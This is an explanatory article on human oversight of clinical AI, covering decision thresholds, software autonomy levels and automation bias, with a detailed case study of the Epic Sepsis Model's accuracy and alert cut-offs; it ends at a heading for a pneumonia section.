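# Human oversight of clinical AI: prediction, diagnosis, recommendation and action

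## How a prediction, a diagnosis, a recommendation and an action differ

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that analyzes information about patients to inform their care or carry out part of it. The field dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when programs such as MYCIN applied hand-written medical rules to a patient's findings. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment*, those programs fell out of use because they were separate from hospitals' main record systems, so clinicians had to retype long lists of findings, and because several of them failed on cases outside their rules. Current systems mostly learn from data. They read scans, estimate the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), summarize records and answer patients' questions. Most are clinical decision support, meaning software that gives health professionals information or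 advice for decisions about patients. A few are autonomous, meaning their output takes effect without a clinician approving each case.

One patient can encounter several AI systems during a single illness. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, describes a 30-year-old man whose watch warns him of a possible irregular heartbeat. A chatbot tells him to contact a cardiologist. Later, an algorithm finds scarring on his heart scan, and his physician asks a language model how the scarring affects the choice between a procedure and a drug. After the visit, an automated caller checks on his progress. AHRQ notes that similar products are already on the market.

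Human oversight means checking, approving and correcting clinical AI. Many proposals for oversight include a "human in the loop". The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* describes this concept as "widely endorsed but poorly defined". The concept is hard to define partly because clinical software produces predictions, diagnoses, recommendations and actions, and checking a probability is a different job from checking a prescription.

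### Four outputs for one patient

A hypothetical 62-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath three weeks after a hip operation. Her doctors worry that she has a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. Such a clot can kill, but the anticoagulants used to treat it, such as heparin, can cause serious bleeding.

A *prediction* is an estimate of how likely something is. For example, software reads the woman's record and displays a 12% chance that she has a clot. Doctors used scoring rules to make such estimates long before AI. The Wells score is one of several that Creager, Barnes and colleagues (2026) set out in a guideline on lung clots for the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. It adds 1.5 points for recent surgery and 1.5 for a heart rate above 100. The woman's surgery and heart rate of 104 give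 her 3 points, which puts her in the "unlikely" group. But the score also adds 3 points if the clinician thinks a clot is more likely than any other explanation, which would move her to "likely". A score that looks like a measurement can therefore depend partly on a clinician's opinion.

A *diagnosis* is a judgment that a patient has a named condition that explains the findings, and others may act on this judgment. The woman's diagnosis would normally come from a CT scan of her lung arteries with injected dye. Creager and colleagues consider a positive scan of this type enough to diagnose a suspected clot.

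A *recommendation* is advice to do something for a particular patient, based on benefits, harms and the patient's wishes as well as probabilities. "Start heparin tonight and admit her" is a recommendation. An *action* is a step that changes care, such as the physician signing the order, the nurse giving the injection or the hospital sending her home. Clinicians use the term "management plan" for all the tests, treatments and follow-up they choose for a patient.

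Each output can be wrong while the other three are sound. The 12% prediction is wrong if it is miscalibrated, for example if 4 or 30 of every 100 patients who receive that figure have a clot, rather than about 12. The figure can be right even if the woman turns out to have no clot, so checking it requires the records of many patients with known outcomes, preferably from a hospital like the one that uses the model. Calibration is not enough, because a model that gave every patient the department's average rate would be well calibrated but would not help doctors tell which patients are at higher risk. The outcomes a model learns from also depend on how doctors treated past patients.

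A diagnosis is true or false of one person. Two figures describe how often a diagnostic test is right. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. If a test scores 90% on both and 1,000 patients take it, 120 of whom have a clot, it flags 108 patients with a clot and 88 without one. A flagged patient then has a 55% chance of having a clot (108 of 196), and a cleared patient has a 1.5% chance (12 of 804). Moving the test's cut-off raises either sensitivity or specificity and lowers the other. Which way to move it depends on how the test is used. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for evaluating AI in heart imaging, gives screening as a case for favoring sensitivity and triage as a case for favoring specificity.

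A recommendation can follow from a correct diagnosis and still be unsuitable for the patient. For most people with a lung clot, the guideline by Creager and colleagues recommends the newer anticoagulant tablets over warfarin. In pregnancy these tablets may cause miscarriage or harm the fetus, so the guideline recommends heparin. Software that identified the clot correctly but had no record of the pregnancy would give dangerous advice if it recommended the tablets. For patients with thrombotic antiphospholipid syndrome, a clotting disorder, the guideline recommends warfarin or a related drug over the newer tablets.

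An action can be wrong even when the prediction, diagnosis and recommendation behind it are correct. Staff often set the heparin dose by weight, and for one common type the dose is 1 milligram per kilogram. If someone types the woman's weight of 154 pounds into a field for kilograms, she receives 154 milligrams instead of 70 and may bleed to death.

Evidence for one output therefore does not carry over to the next. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, cites an ovarian cancer trial called MRC OV05/EORTC 55955. A rise in the blood marker CA-125 can give early warning that the cancer has returned, but in the trial, starting chemotherapy because of that warning did not lengthen patients' lives. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, makes the same point when it says that the first question to ask of any AI tool is what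 decision it changes. By that standard, "predicts deterioration" is too vague a purpose, because it leaves open what staff should do differently when the prediction appears.

### When is a disease likely enough to treat?

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula that connects a prediction to a recommendation. It gives the treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating is expected to do more good than harm. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, lay out its parts. There are four possible results: the patient has the disease or does not, and the doctor treats or does not. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, that is, how much better off that person is with treatment than without it. Let H be the net harm of treating someone who does not have it. If the probability of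 disease is p, treatment brings an expected gain of p × B and an expected loss of (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at

p* = H / (H + B)

and a doctor who wants the best expected result treats when p is above p*.

Suppose the hospital's only CT scanner is broken until morning, and the woman's doctor must decide whether to give her anticoagulants when her risk of a clot is 12%. Assume that treatment brings 9 units of benefit to a patient with a clot and 1 unit of harm to a patient without one. The units are arbitrary, since only the ratio of benefit to harm matters. The risk threshold for treatment is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Her risk is above it, so the doctor should treat. The expected benefit is 0.12 × 9 = 1.08 units, and the expected harm is 0.88 × 1 = 0.88 units.

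Another patient with the same 12% prediction might have bled from a stomach ulcer last month. If that history raises H to 3 and leaves B at 9, the threshold becomes 3 / (3 + 9), or 25%. The doctor should then hold off, because the expected loss is now 2.64 and the expected gain is still 1.08. In practice, B would fall too, because a person with a clot can also bleed. If B fell to 7, the threshold would be 30%.

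The same prediction has supported two opposite recommendations, and neither is a mistake. The recommendations differ because B and H differ. B and H depend partly on medical facts, such as how often such patients bleed, and partly on values, such as how bad a bleed is compared with a clot. Making the 12% more accurate cannot settle how bad a bleed is compared with a clot.

Real figures for lung clots vary just as widely. *Dual processing model of medical decision-making* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2012), which Pauker co-wrote, assumes that a quarter of untreated patients die and that heparin prevents 70% to 90% of those deaths. B is therefore a reduction in deaths of 17.5 to 22.5 percentage points. The threshold is 22.2% in the worst case, with harm from life-threatening bleeding at 5%, and 1.6% in the best case. (The paper prints the best-case harm as 0.037%, but its benefit-to-harm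 ratio of 60.8 requires 0.37%.) A patient at 12% falls between the two thresholds. The evidence for B is also weaker than the decimals suggest. The one randomized trial of anticoagulation against none that Creager and colleagues cite dates from 1960 and had only 35 patients, with five deaths in the untreated group and none in the treated group, though later observational studies also suggest a benefit.

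Doctors do not follow the formula. According to the 2012 paper, few would give anticoagulants at such low probabilities, and most experts at the time wanted more than 95% certainty. The paper attributes this to regret. A doctor who caused a fatal bleed in a patient without a clot may feel worse than one who missed a clot, and a doctor whose last patient bled badly may want even more certainty. The paper does not treat this as simply irrational. It predicts that strict use of the formula would lead to much wasteful treatment, because most approved treatments do far more good than harm, so their thresholds are very low.

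Patients differ as much as doctors do in the level of risk at which they would choose treatment. In their 2018 paper, Djulbegovic and colleagues examined whether people who have finished treatment for a first clot should stay on an anticoagulant. In the trial they used, 7.1% of patients on placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% on the drug, and they put the added risk of bleeding at 4.8%. For a patient who considers a bleed and a clot equally bad, the drug is worth taking if the risk of another clot exceeds 5.9%. Most patients rate a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%.

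The same paper warns against using the original formula when "disease" means the event that the drug should prevent, because the formula assumes that the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent. Using it this way for repeat clots counts the clots twice and gives an absurd threshold of 83%. The correct method is to take the underlying condition as certain and calculate what risk of a future event justifies the drug, which the paper puts at 5.9%. The problem does not arise for the woman in the emergency department, provided that her doctor asks whether she has a clot now and measures benefit by another outcome, such as survival.

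Software that makes recommendations has to contain some version of B and H, even if nobody wrote them down. The formula also gives the ratio of benefit to harm that a threshold implies. An alert that tells doctors to treat everyone above 10% implies that the benefit is nine times the harm, and an alert set at 5% implies nineteen times. *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* objects that most treatment algorithms aim for the longest life expectancy, when a patient may care more about having less pain. A hospital that buys such a system also adopts the values built into it.

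Doctors usually have a third choice, which is to find out more. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a test to the model and derived two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat at once, because the test's risks and errors outweigh what it could add. Testing makes sense only between the two. The guideline for lung clots is similar. Patients with a probability above 50% go straight to imaging. Those below 15% need no further tests if they also meet every item on a short list. The woman does not meet every item, because she is over 50 and has had recent surgery, so she needs a blood test first.

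The four outputs also do not always arrive in order. Creager and colleagues consider it reasonable to start anticoagulation before the scan if imaging is delayed, the patient's bleeding risk is low and the suspected clot is in one of the more severe categories. The clinician then acts on a prediction, before the diagnosis is made. This advice rests on expert opinion, and its supporting text refers to patients with a high probability of a clot, so a stable patient at 12% would probably wait for the scan regardless of the illustrative numbers above.

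### Diagnosis is partly a decision too

Diagnosis involves value judgments, as recommendation does, so it is not purely a matter of fact that a machine could settle alone. The blood test for clots shows why. It measures D-dimer, a substance that the body releases as clots break down. A low level makes a lung clot unlikely, but a high level proves little, because surgery, age and many illnesses also raise it. The traditional cut-off is 500 micrograms per liter. As more and more scans came back negative, doctors looked for safe ways to order fewer, and one way is to raise the cut-off for people over 50 to ten times their age.

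Suppose the woman's level is 580. That same result can be normal or abnormal, depending on how the cut-off is set. It is above the traditional cut-off, so she would need a scan, but below the age-adjusted cut-off of 620 for someone her age, so the search for a clot could stop. A third rule, the YEARS algorithm, sets the cut-off at 1,000 for a patient who is not coughing blood, has no signs of a clot in the leg and has a more likely explanation for her symptoms than a lung clot. The cut-off drops to 500 if her doctor thinks a lung clot is the most likely explanation.

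An agreed error rate justifies the looser rules. Creager and colleagues state that the accepted failure rate for ruling out a lung clot is 2%, and the looser cut-offs stay within it. In a study of 3,346 patients, 0.3% of those over 50 whose levels fell between the old and new cut-offs had a clot within three months. Doctors arrived at the 2% by weighing the harm of missed clots against the harm of needless scans, the same kind of weighing that sets the treatment threshold. No measurement could have produced that figure, so when software reports "clot ruled out", its report depends on a judgment about how many missed clots are tolerable.

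Telling a patient the diagnosis is also a decision. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study from rural Burkina Faso, uses the term "decision threshold" instead of "treatment threshold" for this reason. A doctor also needs to be sure enough of a diagnosis before telling someone they have an untreatable disease or referring them to a larger hospital.

A diagnosis is more a matter of fact than a recommendation is. If two radiologists disagree about whether there is a clot in a patient's lung, one of them is wrong, and a later scan could show which. But two patients with the same clot and the same risk of bleeding can make different choices about staying on anticoagulants for years without either being wrong.

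### Who usually does what

In a hospital, different people carry out these steps. Laboratory staff measure the D-dimer and imaging staff run the scanner. They are responsible for the quality of the measurements and normally have no say in the treatment. A nurse records the heart rate, oxygen level and weight used in the prediction, and is often the first to notice that a patient is getting worse. The radiologist who reads the scan and the emergency physician who ordered it are jointly responsible for the diagnosis of a clot. The treating physician recommends a treatment based on that diagnosis and then orders it. Before a nurse gives the injection, a pharmacist checks the dose against the patient's weight and kidney function and looks for conflicts with other drugs. The patient supplies much of the evidence, is the authority on what matters to her, and may refuse.

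These handovers are slow, but they catch mistakes. A pharmacist who sees 154 milligrams ordered for a 70-kilogram woman will call to question the order. When one program goes from the record to the order in a single step, the hospital has to decide which of those checks to keep.

In practice, staffing doesn't always follow the list. In a small hospital at night, one emergency physician may read the scan, make the diagnosis, choose the drug and sign the order, with nobody else reviewing the case until morning. In large hospitals, several people can share one role. For patients at higher risk, Creager and colleagues recommend a pulmonary embolism response team. One designated physician answers a page, gathers the facts and judges how severe the case is. Where necessary, specialists from several departments then confer by phone or video and agree on a recommendation. Studies show that such teams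 get patients onto effective anticoagulation sooner, but the evidence on deaths is mixed. Half a dozen people share the single role of treating physician in this arrangement, and somebody must still weigh the treatment for the particular patient and answer for the choice.

### How much authority the software has

What software produces is separate from what it may do without approval. A system could make excellent recommendations and have no power to act on them, and a crude rule could have the power to place orders. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a five-level scale for how much software may do without approval. The table uses the paper's names for the levels and adds examples based on the suspected clot.

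| Level | Name | What it could mean for the woman with a suspected clot |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The screen shows her 12% risk beside her latest results. |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | The screen also shows advice to start heparin. |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | The software fills in the heparin order, dose included, and the order goes nowhere until a physician signs it. |
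| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The software orders a D-dimer test by itself for any adult who meets criteria that the hospital has set. |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | The software runs her anticoagulation for months, changing doses and follow-up as results come in. |

Two boundaries on the scale matter most. The first is between A1 and A2, where software begins to prepare orders that are ready to run. A physician still decides, but approving a finished order takes only a click, whereas writing one from advice requires thinking about the drug and the dose. Liu and Liu therefore require an authorization at A2 that is explicit, informed and specific to the case. The second boundary is between A2 and A3, where software may act without approval of the individual case at the time. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, draws the same line, stating that drafting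 a set of orders for a clinician's approval and placing an order are "not equivalent levels of agency".

Liu and Liu apply the scale to a task and an action within a particular workflow, never to a product as a whole. One program could be at A3 for ordering blood tests and at A1 for heparin. They treat greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital may stay at A1 or A2 permanently. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* cautions against reading such scales as a measure of skill, since a very capable system has little authority if a clinician must approve each step. The A0 to A4 scale is new, and nobody has yet shown that two hospitals would classify the same system the same way. Liu and Liu say independent studies should test agreement between raters, among other things, and they do not present their examples as evidence that delegated action is safe.

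The second boundary also separates two forms of oversight. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each case before anything happens to the patient, as at A2. With supervision after the fact, the system acts first and people check some or all cases later. Usage varies, and a diagram from AMIA includes a middle category, "on the loop", in which a person watches the software act and steps in if needed. It also has an "out of the loop" category for software that acts without human review.

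Supervision after the fact suits errors that people can still correct. An unnecessary D-dimer test wastes a little blood and money, and a weekly audit would show whether the software orders too many. The same audit could find a double dose of heparin too late to help the patient who received it. The review of AI in healthcare therefore places human oversight before actions that are irreversible or have grave consequences, and it warns against adding a nominal check at the end. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes that a hospital split its workflow into small tasks and grade each by clinical risk, urgency, how easily someone can verify the output, and how much the task depends on a physician's knowledge of the context. High-stakes judgments that are hard to verify would stay with physicians.

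Approval before an action protects the patient only if the person approving would notice an error. The main threat is automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the system did not flag. The physician who signs the heparin order with the wrong weight in it has made the first kind of mistake. An example of the second kind, which is harder to spot afterwards, is a physician who never considers a clot in a breathless patient because the software displayed no warning. AHRQ points out that clinicians who trust the software too little spend time rechecking everything and may gain nothing from it, whereas those who trust it most save the most time and are the least likely to catch its mistakes.

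The order in which a clinician sees the case and the software's output may matter. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) distinguishes two common workflows. In a sequential workflow, the clinician reviews the case before seeing the output and making a final decision. In a concurrent workflow, the output is on the screen from the start. Both count as having a human in the loop, but a radiologist in the sequential workflow has her own opinion to compare with the output, while in the concurrent one she may never form an opinion of her own.

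## A hospital sepsis score and the staff who answer its alerts

Sepsis is organ failure that occurs when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. According to the review *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis*, it accounted for about 21.4 million deaths in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths worldwide. Its early signs, such as fever, a fast pulse and confusion, are common in hospital patients who do not have it, and no single test confirms it. Blood cultures, which test for bacteria, are slow and miss many infections. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research that links each hour without treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. An alarm that went off before the staff noticed anything would therefore be valuable.

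Experts also disagree about which patients have sepsis. Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern US. Sepsis-3, the definition most common in research, gave 5,832 cases. A definition for public health surveillance gave 3,881, and one for reporting hospital quality gave 2,366. The measured accuracy of a sepsis alert therefore depends on which definition the evaluators used.

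### From a score to a dose of antibiotics

The most widely used sepsis alarm in the US comes from Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic record software to hospitals. Epic released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). The model uses information already in the patient's record, which in the current version includes age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and drugs given.

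The score is a number from 0 to 100, which the software recalculates about every 15 minutes. It ranks patients by risk, but Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. When the score reaches a cut-off, the software displays an alert. Epic suggested a cut-off between 5 and 8 for the first version. The hospital operations committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical center, chose 6, as Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*.

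Suppose a 70-year-old man is recovering from bowel surgery in a hospital with that cut-off. At 2:00 a.m. his score is 4. His nurse then records a temperature of 38.4°C and a pulse of 112, the laboratory posts a high white cell count, and his next score is 7. An alert appears on the nurse's screen, but it does not name an infection or a drug. The nurse repeats the measurements, checks whether he is confused and calls the physician on duty.

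The physician examines him and considers other explanations for the numbers, such as pain, dehydration or the normal inflammation after an operation. She suspects that his bowel is leaking, so she orders blood cultures, a scan and a test for lactate, a substance that builds up when organs are short of oxygen. Sepsis is now her working diagnosis. Antibiotics can cause allergic reactions and severe diarrhea and encourage resistant bacteria, so she orders them before the results come back only if his risk is above the treatment threshold. If she does, a pharmacist checks the order and the nurse gives the first dose.

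Hospitals send the alert to different people. In the children's emergency departments described in *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), it interrupts the nurse's work on screen and prompts staff to call a "sepsis huddle", a short meeting about the patient. Elsewhere the physician or a pharmacist receives it too. In each case the software ranks lowest on Liu and Liu's scale of authority, because a person must order any treatment.

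### The 2021 validation

The first version was already in wide use when Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019, and compared the scores with the patients' outcomes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

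Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect score has an AUC of 1 and a coin toss has 0.5. The Epic model had 0.63, well below the figures that the company had reported. At a cut-off of 6 it flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. For every 1,000 admissions, the counts come to roughly this:

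| Per 1,000 admissions | Patient developed sepsis | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 true alerts | 159 false alerts |
| No alert | 44 missed cases | 774 |

About one flagged patient in eight had sepsis, and most of those patients got antibiotics promptly anyway. Only 183 correctly flagged patients, about 5 per 1,000 admissions, had not received antibiotics in time. The hospital would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one of these.

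Epic disputed the findings. The company argued in a statement, covered by Healthcare IT News in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, that a higher cut-off is more suitable when the alerts go to attending physicians and nurses. A higher cut-off would have reduced the 159 false alerts, but it could only have added to the 44 missed cases. One of the researchers said that Epic's own analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. He said Epic's definition relied on billing codes and was too imprecise to be useful in care, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

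False alerts take up time and can cause alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alarms because so few of them matter. Michigan Medicine paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the changed mix of patients may have made the model less accurate. It adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when a hospital is short of resources.

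### Had the clinicians already noticed?

An alert is useful only if it gives staff new information. Kamran and colleagues studied this in 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, the first such order came before the patient met the formal definition of sepsis.

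They then calculated the model's accuracy three times. With every score up to discharge, the AUC was 0.87 and the model caught 79% of cases. With only the scores from before the patient met the definition, the AUC was 0.62 and the model caught 38%. With only the scores from before the clinicians' first sign of suspicion, the AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, and the model caught 20%.

One reason is that the first version used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a physician suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, the score rises at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal definition at 2:00. The model is credited with predicting sepsis almost two hours early, but its score rose partly because the physician already suspected sepsis. Early scores are also based on fewer test results, which may explain some of the drop. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues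 (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a similar problem at two county emergency departments, where the model caught 14.7% of cases and the median warning time was zero minutes.

### The TREWS study

The most prominent evidence for sepsis alerts comes from a different product, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Clinicians who receive a TREWS alert are asked to evaluate the patient and confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. In 2022, Adams and colleagues published results in *Nature Medicine* from five hospitals where TREWS monitored 590,736 patients. The main analysis covered the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the alert identified before they received antibiotics (summarized in the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*). After adjustment for severity of illness, in-hospital mortality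 was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares fast responses with slow ones and has no group without alerts. The study also didn't assign response times at random. A nurse with four patients can answer an alert sooner than a nurse with eight and can also give better care in other ways. Clinicians may also confirm clear-cut cases quickly and hesitate over patients with several illnesses, who are more likely to die regardless of their care.

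A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. A well-staffed ward confirms 90 of its 100 alerts in time, and 10% of its patients die. A short-staffed ward confirms 30 of its 100, and 20% die. Assume that confirming an alert does not affect survival. Then 15 of the 120 patients with confirmed alerts die (12.5%), as do 15 of the 80 others (18.8%). The gap of six points comes entirely from the difference between the wards. Statistical adjustment can correct for recorded age and illness, but much less for how busy or attentive the staff were.

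Researchers can sometimes better estimate an alert's effect without a randomized trial by comparing patients just above its cut-off with those just below. The two groups are nearly alike, but only patients above the cut-off trigger the alert. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes such a study by Gallo and colleagues, in which a score for general deterioration prompted a meeting between nurse and physician. Among patients near the cut-off, the alert and meeting reduced the share who needed an escalation of care by 10.4 percentage points. This is better evidence that an alert can help, although the score covered deterioration of any kind rather than sepsis alone, and the result applies only to patients near the cut-off.

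### Randomized trials

The trial with the strongest result on deaths tested an alert that didn't use machine learning. The SCREEN trial, reported in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, ran at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia between 2019 and 2021. Its 45 wards switched on the alert in random order, and before each ward's switch the software recorded alerts without showing them. The alert was triggered when a patient had any two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. According to NEJM Clinician, both the nurse and the physician received the alert and had to acknowledge and document it.

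The trial covered 60,055 patients. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports that within 12 hours of an alert, staff who could see it were 30% more likely to test lactate and more than twice as likely to order fluids. The adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower. Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* objects that the absolute difference was small and that the published conclusion does not mention that the trial counted only deaths in hospital. Critical Care Reviews accepts that a small effect can matter across many hospitals, but says it must be weighed against the harm from false positives and unnecessary antibiotics.

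Trials of machine-learning alerts have been smaller, with mixed results. Scott and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department*, tested an alert in four children's emergency departments in Colorado. They hoped more children would receive treatment before going into shock, when blood pressure fails. The share who received early treatment was 39% both with and without the alert, and the alert had no clear effect on shock or on the time to antibiotics.

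Two trials in adults found faster treatment with alerts. In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, although the median time fell by only four minutes. At a US emergency department, an alert that also notified a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the group without the alert. Notifying the pharmacist, whose job is to get the drug ready, may have mattered as much as the score, but the trial tested the two together, so their separate effects are unknown.

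Faster or more complete care has not reliably reduced deaths. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* reports a trial in which software paged clinicians when a patient with suspected sepsis was at risk of missing a step in the guidelines. More patients received the full set of steps when clinicians were paged (22.7% against 17.1%), but mortality was similar (8.4% against 8.3%). The trial was too small to detect a modest difference in mortality. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* reports a 2026 trial in which 66 emergency physicians received either feedback on their sepsis care produced with a language model or the usual feedback. Compliance with the national quality measure was 82.9% with the language-model feedback and 70.1% with the usual feedback, but Clinical Trials Arena reports no significant effect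 on 30-day mortality.

### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can train it on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still used the original.

Wong, Currey and colleagues followed the new version through 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, with the old version running silently in the background. The new one did better at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. To compare sites, the researchers found the cut-off at each that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. Their published rates give approximately these figures per 1,000 visits:

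| Health system | Cut-off score | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 25 | 160 | 16 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 38 | 110 | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 21 | 60 | 14 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 11 | 40 | 7 |

A hospital that copied its cut-off from another could set it much too high or too low, since a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. The count of missed cases is also too low. The model is unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period, which removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

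Dutta and colleagues ran the new version at Mass General Brigham without showing its scores to anyone, so the alerts could not influence care. The AUC was 0.89 under the sepsis definition they had used to train the model. A cut-off of 9, which gave the best statistical balance, caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all visits, and only about one in nine flagged visits involved sepsis. No cut-off produced alerts that were right more than half the time.

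A high AUC can hide this problem because it is usually calculated from only each patient's highest score, while a nurse sees alerts one at a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the new version when each patient counts once and 0.62 when each prediction counts separately, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

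The new version depends less on clinicians having already acted. In the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, the AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. For patients the score flagged correctly, the median warning before that order was 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the site. Dutta and colleagues also found no loss of accuracy before orders for cultures or intravenous antibiotics, though the AUC fell to 0.75 before the first lactate test. On this evidence, Kamran and colleagues' main criticism of the first version applies much less to the second.

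The Sepsis-3 definition used in both studies is still flawed, because a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if clinicians order a culture or antibiotics, and the four-site study required both. A patient whose sepsis everyone overlooked may therefore count as healthy, although an alarm could help that patient most. An alert can also appear correct because it prompted the orders that made a doubtful case meet the definition. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports that 153 clinicians, shown eight real cases, would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patients met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model trained to predict when patients will meet the definition is therefore predicting a later point than the one at which doctors want to act.

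Neither study measured whether the new version saves lives, and both call for research that does. Dutta and colleagues know of one study that suggests a benefit from Epic's model. It found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced an alert based on the first version than before. They consider this comparison prone to bias, because staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care doesn't improve.

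### Who answers for the cut-off?

A sepsis alert has a human in the loop in the strict sense, but that person sees only part of what the software does. The nurse can catch a false alert by examining the patient, whereas a missed case never appears on her screen for her to review. In the 2021 figures, her oversight covers the 181 patients per 1,000 who trigger an alert and none of the 44 whose sepsis the software missed. Staff have to notice those 44 without help, and automation bias makes that less likely if the absence of an alert reassures them. The nurse is also poorly placed to judge the score itself, because the formula is proprietary and she has little time. The same difficulty arises in how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software for urgent decisions.

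The cut-off determines how many patients fall into each group, and the hospital sets it in advance. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes one such choice. The hospital's earlier alert had produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped engaging with it. For the replacement, the hospital chose a cut-off intended to avoid alert fatigue, and the alert caught 76% of cases instead of the planned 80%. Accepting more missed cases to keep the staff's attention was reasonable, because an alert doesn't help patients if everyone ignores it. But no bedside nurse could have made or corrected that decision.

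The cut-off for an alert can reasonably be much lower than the threshold for giving antibiotics, because an unnecessary bedside visit does far less harm than an unnecessary drug. But when busy staff treat the alert as a diagnosis and order antibiotics for everyone it flags, the cut-off for examining patients becomes the cut-off for treating them, even though nobody weighed the harms of treatment when choosing it.

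Epic gives its customers much of the responsibility for fitting the model to local conditions. In April 2026 a spokesperson told Vaidya, a health care reporter, that local validation and customization are consistent with the company's guidance to customers. A hospital can do that work only if it has analysts who can count its missed cases. Epic remains responsible for the model's design and the accuracy figures it publishes. The physician is responsible for the diagnosis and the antibiotics, and the nurse for her response to the alerts she receives. The hospital's leaders are responsible for the cut-off, who receives the alerts and whether enough staff are on duty to respond.

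## A pneumonia risk model that would have misled treatment

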